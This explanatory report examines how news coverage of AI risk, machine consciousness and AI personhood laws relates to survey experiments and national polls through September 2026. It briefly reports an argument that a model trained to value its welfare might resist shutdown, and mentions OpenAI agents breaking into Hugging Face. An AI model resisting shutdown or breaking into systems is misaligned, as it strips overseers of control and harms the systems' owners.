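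Someone who followed the news that year could have read that the theory was a front-runner and, three months later, that it was bogus. Readers could not learn from either description which parts of the theory can be tested. Researchers can calculate phi for very small systems, and the theory's supporters had committed to predictions about brain activity, some of which failed. This makes the theory more testable than a pseudo-technical claim, but no experiment can reveal whether a grid of logic gates has experiences. Reporters can distinguish the theory's testable parts from its speculative core by asking supporters which results would make them give up each part.

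The dispute also affects reassuring claims. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* applies integrated information theory to the design that LaMDA shares with most other language models, and concludes that LaMDA could not be conscious. That may well be right, but anyone who agrees with the 124 signatories needs a different argument for it.

### Should anyone protect a chatbot?

AI companies have to decide how to treat their models before the science is settled. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. That uncertainty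 is enough to justify the ban if it barely restricts users and the models might be able to suffer.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned that companies would soon be able to build systems that merely seem conscious, and that people would then campaign for their rights. He has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he thinks telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

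This second argument would hold even if no machine ever felt anything, because a model that had learned to put its own welfare first might resist being switched off. It isn't an objection to a rule about how customers behave, since such a rule need not teach the model anything. It applies better to what Anthropic writes for use in training, which tells Claude that not undermining human oversight should generally come before its other aims. Researchers could test whether that instruction is enough to prevent resistance by training otherwise identical models with and without statements about their welfare.

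TechSpot's headline assumes that the AI has feelings to protect, and so attributes to Anthropic a belief the company hasn't expressed. The AP's advice about using human language to describe AI would have improved the story.

People can doubt that machines are conscious and still worry about AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious and that granting them personhood would be disastrous, partly because people could lose control of them. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Hoel and Aguirre also argue that a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that running these systems as swarms makes the problem worse. If a thousand copies of a model are working at once, it isn't clear whether the law should count one person or a thousand.

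### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being liable for damage. Companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they feel pain, so a state can refuse personhood to AI without taking a view on consciousness. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have refused it, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

Other bills would declare that AI is not sentient. Ohio's House Bill 469 would do this and bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or running a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Missouri House's *HB 1746* would declare them non-sentient "for all purposes under State law". A legislature can decide how courts must treat a chatbot, but a statute would not prevent a future system from suffering if it were capable of suffering.

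Coverage of the famous consciousness episodes can't explain where these laws began. Idaho's legislature passed its measure by the end of March 2022, over two months before most people had heard of Lemoine. Fox News notes that Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, land and plants, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking about campaigns to give nature legal rights as well as AI.

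News stories probably influenced some of the later bills. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told the Oklahoma Voice that "we're starting to see stories of people trying to marry AI companions", and that people were asking whether the systems were sentient. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett defended the marriage ban by telling News From The States, "It's actually happened, okay?" But his main reasons were religious and legal. He believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and he wants courts to be able to hold a person responsible.

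Lawmakers also borrow from one another. Missouri's 2026 bill repeats much of the Missouri House's *HB 1462*, which a different sponsor had introduced the year before, so no new scare was needed to prompt it. LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB1746* (2026) records that the 2026 bill passed one committee in February and went to another in March.

Concern about responsibility for harm is a recurring motive for proposals to deny AI personhood, but it is easy to miss in the headlines. In September 2026, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) led with personhood. Two days later, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) led with liability. Both headlines were accurate,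 but someone who saw only the first might have thought the proposal came from a worry about machines becoming conscious.

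## What do experiments show about the effect of news stories on readers?

The clearest evidence on whether a story changes readers' minds comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers to the same questions. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike in age, politics, temperament and other relevant traits, including ones the researchers didn't measure. A difference in answers that is too large to be explained by chance must therefore come from the texts.

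Participants in these experiments don't read the news as they normally would. Researchers pay them to read a text they might otherwise have scrolled past. They usually see it once, with no rival story beside it, and answer questions within minutes. Some may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. These experiments can therefore measure how a story affects people who read it, but not how many people would have read it or whether the effect lasts.

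### Extinction headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people from the recruitment site Prolific. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

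In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in style. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it also means that the experiments tested frightening subject matter in the prose of a sober newspaper. Tabloid-style writing might have had a different effect.

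Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on three measures. Capability was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. Likelihood was how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years, and impact was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

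| Rating (scale) | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| Capability, existential risks (1–10) | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability, present harms (1–5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Capability, present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact, present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

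The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. By the usual standard, about one test in 20 looks significant when there is no real effect, so 69 tests could produce three or four false positives.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but the effect was small. The average rating rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not changing. The rise on the ten-point scale was an even smaller share of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the correction. The capability question is also ambiguous, as Hoes and Gilardi recognised after the first experiment, because a person could think AI *capable* of ending humanity and still think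 it very unlikely to do so.

The same headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Most of the changes were small increases. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. This is the paper's best evidence that extinction stories crowd out other worries, but the June experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. A rough calculation from the June P value gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as the one in May is implausible, but a much smaller one is still possible.

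Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, which is sensible because some are already happening. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, presented this as a finding about emotion, with a picture caption stating that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". But ratings of capability and likelihood don't measure fear. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks and present harms about the same. Human extinction would be far worse than present harms, so this suggests that the scale measured the size of a disaster only crudely.

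### The distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested a common complaint in 2023, that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. That June, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in an opinion article for *Scientific American*, accused "AI doomers" of trying to focus the world's attention on a fantasy. They urged policymakers to rely on research into the harm that automated systems do to poor and minority families.

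The argument that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's more immediate harms now looks weak as a claim about ordinary readers. People who have just read five headlines about the end of humanity still care about biased software and job losses, and there is some evidence that they care slightly more. This is roughly what one would expect, since hearing a new reason to distrust a technology seldom makes the old reasons seem weaker.

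But many critics worried more about institutions than about readers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical dangers "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A survey participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but newspapers have limited space, and a reporter who spends the week on an extinction warning can't spend it on a wrongful arrest. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers replied that other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, a claim that experiments on readers can't test.

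The limited evidence on funders does not suggest that funding for work on AI's present harms fell after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings, and because grants take months to arrange, some of the decisions may have been made before the warnings were published.

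Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI, responded to the experiments by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the political version of the argument has failed too, because campaigners on present harms and on AI safety have often benefited from each other's work despite being reluctant to cooperate.

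Five months after the experiments appeared, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) still argued that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance, though they said they take long-term risks seriously. Their argument, made in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is about how governments should frame the problem, so it could be right even if readers are not distracted.

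### Longer articles

Five headlines are limited exposure, and researchers have also tested whole articles. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) gave each of 176 students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed the benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another stressed the dangers, such as insurers who raise a customer's fees at the first sign of depression. The third included both, and the fourth included neither.

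The articles had almost no detectable effect. Students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the separate effects of each would predict, and Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. But the thesis tests three effects on each of 12 outcomes, and 36 tests would produce about two such results by chance. The experiment was also too small to rule much out, since with roughly 88 students on each side of a comparison, it would usually have missed an effect as large as a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not check whether the students had read the article.

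When Obozintsev asked the students what AI brought to mind, their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet". The version of the article they had read made no clear difference to what they wrote. Films may have already given them frightening images of AI, in which case one more worrying article about mood-reading software would have added little.

Very short messages don't change opinions much either. In an experiment Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 55% of participants who read a one-sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI. Support was 58% among those who saw no message and 59% among those who read a favourable sentence.

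A 2025 study in *Science Communication* had a much stronger result. In May 2024, researchers had American adults read either a mock news article of about 400 words or, as a control, a one-sentence definition of AI. The article had two versions, which presented AI as either a benefit or a threat to health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the favourable version, for example, software tailored lessons to each pupil, while in the unfavourable one pupils might never learn to write. The analysis included answers from about 3,000 people.

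On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised readers' expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. Agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its risks rose by 0.24 points after the favourable article and fell by 0.67 after the unfavourable one. The journal article reports the same two changes in support for developing AI further, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and slightly lowered confidence in science, while the favourable one changed neither.

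These effects are large for a few minutes' reading, but they come from combining every argument on one side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument about jobs from that of the argument about surveillance. The survey also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while impatient people in the control group stayed in because they had no article to read. If impatient people think differently about AI, part of the gap between the groups comes from this uneven removal rather than from the articles.

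Those two articles differ in what they claim as well as in how frightening they are. An experiment on sensationalism would ideally describe the same danger in different tones. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, comes closer. It reports an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles on existential risk or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One discussed only the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to prevent it, and one moved from fear to hope.

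The fearful article raised estimates of the risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, but readers found it less credible than the hopeful article. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance.

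So fear isn't necessary to win support for regulation, and it reduces credibility somewhat. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there was only one article for each tone, and the hopeful one also contained extra information about solutions, which may have mattered more than its tone. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses and therefore asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

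### From worry to action

People can become more worried about AI without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

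The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least, so every message came up about three times per person. A message gets a high score if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least, and a score of zero if they pick it equally often as either.

Of the themes tested, jobs ranked first overall, children also ranked high, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

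Some message has to rank last, even if all of them work. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show that the extinction messages were unpersuasive or put people off. Participants also only compared sentences and didn't have to sign or write anything. Each theme had just three messages, so one weak message can pull down the score for the whole theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real.

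The paper is also openly meant to help plan a campaign. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they write that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction message do badly. But most of the paper argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, and the test supports that strategy. They attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which is plausible, but the test did not examine it.

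None of this contradicts Hoes and Gilardi, because extinction headlines can slightly raise readers' ratings of what AI is capable of even if those readers find a message about their children's safety more compelling. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* draws on the Hoes and Gilardi result and argues that warnings of extinction do not harm other causes and have won over politicians, but are the wrong way to start a conversation with the public.

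### Ten months of ChatGPT news

If single articles can shift opinion, people who read more pessimistic coverage of AI should become more pessimistic about it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the Netherlands between January and October 2023 in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They surveyed the same adults four times, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start and 750 at the end, and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the print and online editions of Dutch news outlets.

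Dubèl and colleagues used a language model to rate each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They then measured how far each article's tone was from neutral, and separately counted strong and weak words, to gauge how powerful the coverage made ChatGPT seem.

The researchers then estimated each person's exposure to this coverage. Suppose someone reads a newspaper five days a week and a news website two days a week. If the newspaper published 10 articles about ChatGPT in the four weeks before a survey and the website published 20, that person's exposure is 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90. The researchers put this total on a logarithmic scale. To measure exposure to a particular tone, they also multiplied each outlet's figure by the outlet's average score for that tone.

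People did seem to learn from news coverage that ChatGPT existed. The share of respondents who had heard of it rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure.

However, neither the tone nor the strength of the coverage predicted how large an effect people thought ChatGPT would have on society, or whether they expected it to make society better or worse. The study was precise enough to make a large effect on the better-or-worse question unlikely. For a typical difference in exposure to negative news, the plausible effect was at most about a tenth of a point in either direction on a seven-point scale.

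The researchers had expected the start of a moral panic, a burst of intense and mostly hostile public debate, but did not find one. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell over the ten months. The researchers acknowledge that their data therefore can't show how news coverage affects people during a panic.

### How both results can be true

An unfavourable article shifted readers by 0.80 points in the *Science Communication* experiment, while months of ordinary coverage had no detectable effect in the Netherlands. Part of the reason is that Dubèl and colleagues knew which outlets people usually used but not which articles they opened, so their estimates averaged people who had read an article with people who hadn't. Suppose an article shifts its readers by 0.80 points, one in ten of the newspaper's regular readers opens it, and half of the effect has faded by the next survey. The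 average shift across all regular readers is then 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 points, too small for the Dutch study to detect.

Dilution would also explain why the study could detect learning. A person can learn that ChatGPT exists just by glimpsing a headline, and will still remember it the next month.

The null result still counts against the idea that small effects accumulate. If 20 such articles had each permanently shifted readers by 0.04 points, regular readers would have moved by 0.80 points. A gap that size should have shown up, provided that some outlets were clearly gloomier than others. It is more likely that most effects fade or cancel out, since people who follow the news see both favourable and unfavourable articles. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the unfavourable article had exactly twice the effect of the favourable one, so two favourable articles would offset one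 unfavourable one if such effects simply added up.

The two kinds of study also measured different beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi asked about existential catastrophe, while the Dutch survey asked whether ChatGPT would be good for society. Someone can find ChatGPT useful for writing letters and still come away from an alarming article believing that its successors might kill everyone.

News may also matter most before people have made up their minds. The Dutch analysis measured changes in opinion between surveys, so it left out how people formed their first opinion of ChatGPT. At the Harvard event on existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, which hints that early information has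 a larger effect. The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't attend, so some of the rise may be politeness towards the speaker.

Finally, the Dutch method compares people who use different outlets. If every newspaper and television channel carries the same alarming story in the same week, everyone may become more worried at once, and the comparison will miss the change. This could have happened in the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development made news around the world. The average answer on whether ChatGPT would make society better fell from 3.58 at the start of the year to 3.32 in March and April, then recovered to 3.54 by the summer. An equally possible explanation is that people who first heard of ChatGPT that spring were more sceptical than those who had heard of it earlier. Repeated national polls are better at detecting a shift that affects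 everyone at once.

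## Does public worry rise when alarming coverage surges?

Alarming coverage of AI has surged twice since ChatGPT appeared, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. Repeated national polls show that Americans became much more worried about AI around the time of the first surge. Evidence of a rise around the second is weaker, partly because several of the most striking poll results from that month have no earlier figures for comparison.

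### Spring 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

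Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for each year. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

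Pew surveyed people in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and again around the end of July 2023, so nearly the whole surge in alarming coverage fell between the two surveys. In the same months, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, teachers began finding machine-written essays, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Any of these events, or news stories about them that weren't sensational, could also have caused the 14-point rise.

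Much of the rise could also have come from small changes in opinion. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by only 5. Someone whose feelings are evenly balanced needs to become only slightly more worried to choose "more concerned". Pew also asked about AI in daily life, not about catastrophe, so a reader of the extinction statement could fear for humanity and still feel equally concerned and excited about everyday AI.

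Americans' concern about AI has not always risen as they heard more about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026) records the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI. That share rose by 7 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while concern rose by 14. Over the next two years, the share rose by another 14 points, but concern fell by 2. This counts against the idea that the amount of news alone drives worry. The unusually frightening news of spring 2023 may still have raised concern, and later coverage may have been mixed enough to keep it steady.

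### Between the surges

Worry specifically about extinction followed a different pattern, first falling and then rising. The polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024, the share had fallen to 36%. YouGov (2025) found that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% at the end of June.

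Gallup, another pollster, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2026) also shows a fall and a recovery.

| Share of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% (February) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April) | 36% (late in the year) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
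| AI does more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

Extinction worry fell after 2023 as the subject left the front pages, as one would expect if the warnings had briefly made the danger more salient. But people also had another year and a half to use ChatGPT without anything terrible happening to them, which may have reassured them more than the change in headlines. There is also no YouGov figure from before the spring of 2023, so the 46% could have been the normal level at the time rather than a peak.

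The recovery in 2025 was small and is harder to connect with the news. YouGov's June sample of 1,112 people had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was similar, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is nearly 6 points, about the size of the rise. Answers to another question shifted more, which makes it more believable that opinion really was souring. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society went from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

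Different worries about AI don't necessarily rise and fall together. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. In June 2025 only 31% did, even though more people were worried about AI ending the human race. If alarming news had made people more worried about AI in general, both worries should have increased.

Pew's steady national average also hides large, opposite shifts in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Coverage could still have had an effect, since the two groups follow different news, but expected job losses are a simpler explanation for the rise among young adults. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs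 in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 barely changed.

Australians have become more wary of AI too. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought AI's potential risks to society outweighed its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier.

### September 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. These events came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and less than two months before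 the American midterm elections.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of these, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This was the month's most quotable number, but a result further down the same release tells more about the effect of the coverage. Quinnipiac had asked before whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives:

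| Quinnipiac poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

So the jump came well before September. Between March and September, after a summer of news about an AI break-in and a month of news about extinction, the figure fell by 2 points, which is too little to count as a real change. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll release of the same title. If the September sample was similar in size, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A surge in worry about daily life as large as the one in the year before March would have shown up.

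The extinction warnings may still have had an effect, since people can reasonably come to think that AI endangers humanity in the long run without changing how much they expect it to help or bother them next week. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments likewise made little difference to worry about present harms. The March release has no matching figure on human survival, but it reports that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, 38% of them very concerned. Worry was therefore already widespread, and the 73% could represent a sharp rise, a small one or none.

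Even after weeks of stories about rogue agents, 52% of people polled by Quinnipiac said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Other polls that month found similar caution about the pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,140 adults conducted by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC between 24 and 28 September. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority,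 and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers.

September's news isn't needed to explain any of this. In May, 71% of Americans had already told YouGov and *The Economist* that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two pollsters with different samples and questions can easily differ by 7 points on the same day, so the gap between 71% and 64% doesn't show that worry fell during the most alarming month of the year. For the same reason, the gap between YouGov's 43% in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't establish a 30-point rise.

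There is some evidence that worry increased. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The change was most striking among one part of the public.

### A partisan rise

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals with this concern has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so their rise alone would lift the national figure by about 5 points.

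Other surveys show the same partisan divide. In the September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

Frightening news alone doesn't explain this well, because conservatives could read about Coxon's resignation too. The two groups use different outlets, and conservative ones may have treated the warnings more sceptically. But people also take cues from politicians they trust or dislike. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, which gave Democrats who already distrusted him a new reason to worry about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, Democrats were more confident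 than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%.

The partisan gap also predates the September coverage. In a survey from February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The comparison among liberals runs from 2023 to 2026, so their worry could have grown at any point in those three years.

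### One poll, three headlines

In mid-September, several outlets covered what appears to be a single poll by Politico. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, stayed close to that result. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the perceived risk as fear. Two days later, Landymore (2026) went further with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

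Judging a risk to be moderate is different from feeling terror. A person can think a bridge has a moderate risk of collapse and feel little fear, especially if they live in another city. The word "now" in Landymore's headline also implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll can't show.

The poll also doesn't show that the public has been misled. Someone who shares the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% might well call the risk moderate, since most people would not get on a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, but someone who thinks the chance is 60% might choose the same answer. The answer "very concerned" is ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether coverage has moved people towards or away from the best evidence, pollsters would have to ask for a probability, then ask again later.

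### Why the polls can't settle it

The wording of a question can change a poll's result by more than any surge of coverage has. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone, and only 2% gave no answer on human survival. In YouGov's online panel, 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, 45% were not, and about 14% chose neither. Leaving out that last group would raise the concerned share to 48% without anyone changing their mind.

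That question also asked about technology without mentioning AI, so its total should include everyone who thinks AI might end the human race, plus people worried only about other technologies, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Yet the result was slightly lower than YouGov's 43% for AI alone eight months earlier. Either worry about AI had fallen in the meantime or, more likely, some people don't think of AI as a danger until a question names it.

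A poll can measure how strongly people react when asked about AI risk but miss how rarely they think about it otherwise. The Argument, an American magazine, polled voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. People who firmly believed extinction was likely would presumably rank AI higher, so many of them probably hold the belief loosely. In a discussion of the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make the issue salient.

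A month of front-page warnings may have changed the 6% figure far more than the one-quarter figure. Pollsters can detect this kind of agenda-setting by asking people, before and after a surge in coverage, to name the country's most important problems without giving them a list.

Real events make it especially hard to tell whether alarming coverage raises worry. Journalists wrote so much about dangerous AI in September 2026 partly because an AI system had done something dangerous in July. If worry rose, the cause might be the exaggeration in the stories, the accurate information in them, or developments that people noticed for themselves. These influences can mix in one person. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's story on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, on the film *Terminator*,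 "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could have had both worries without reading a sensational article, since the film came out in 1984 and a truck driver can easily imagine driverless trucks.

Worry can also precede coverage. Editors notice what readers click on, and campaigners in an election year talk about what already bothers voters. According to Rutgers, half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned, and the share who were angry about AI had grown from 19% to 30% since late 2024. Among people who used AI every day, and so knew it from more than the news, 48% were worried.

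A survey that happened to be running when Coxon resigned could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare people who answered in the days before with those who answered just after. Little else would have changed in so short a time, so a sudden rise in worry would suggest that the news caused it. Researchers could then question the same people again a few months later to see whether the rise lasted. But Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare and that most surveys give only a snapshot. YouGov's series on extinction, for example, has gaps of many months, so it could miss a brief scare.

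### Were the September stories sensational?

Critics of that month's reporting complained that journalists repeated predictions of disaster without saying what supported them. The headline of Linehan's (2026) *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, captures the reader's problem well. According to its summary, coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers".

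The complaint has merit because Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate. Readers can't check it the way they might check a claim about a drug trial, and a resignation doesn't supply the missing evidence, however much the person gave up by resigning. Repetition makes this worse. If fifty outlets report the same warning from the same researcher, readers may think fifty newsrooms have investigated it, when perhaps none has. Landymore's summary of the Politico poll also suggests that the public is "buying" AI leaders' claims about the power of their own technology, which would make the warnings a source of criti-hype.

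That suspicion fits Coxon badly, since Coxon had left the company and was attacking it. (Whether such warnings are sincere, and whether people trust them, is a separate matter.)

Defenders of the coverage could point out that the events were real. A researcher at a leading AI company had quit over the danger of its work, and the company's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down. Reporters could confirm both without knowing how likely extinction is. People at AI companies also see unreleased models and internal tests, so their opinions are some evidence even when they can't publish their reasons. The warnings also followed the attack on Hugging Face. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, which is a fair description of what had changed since 2023.

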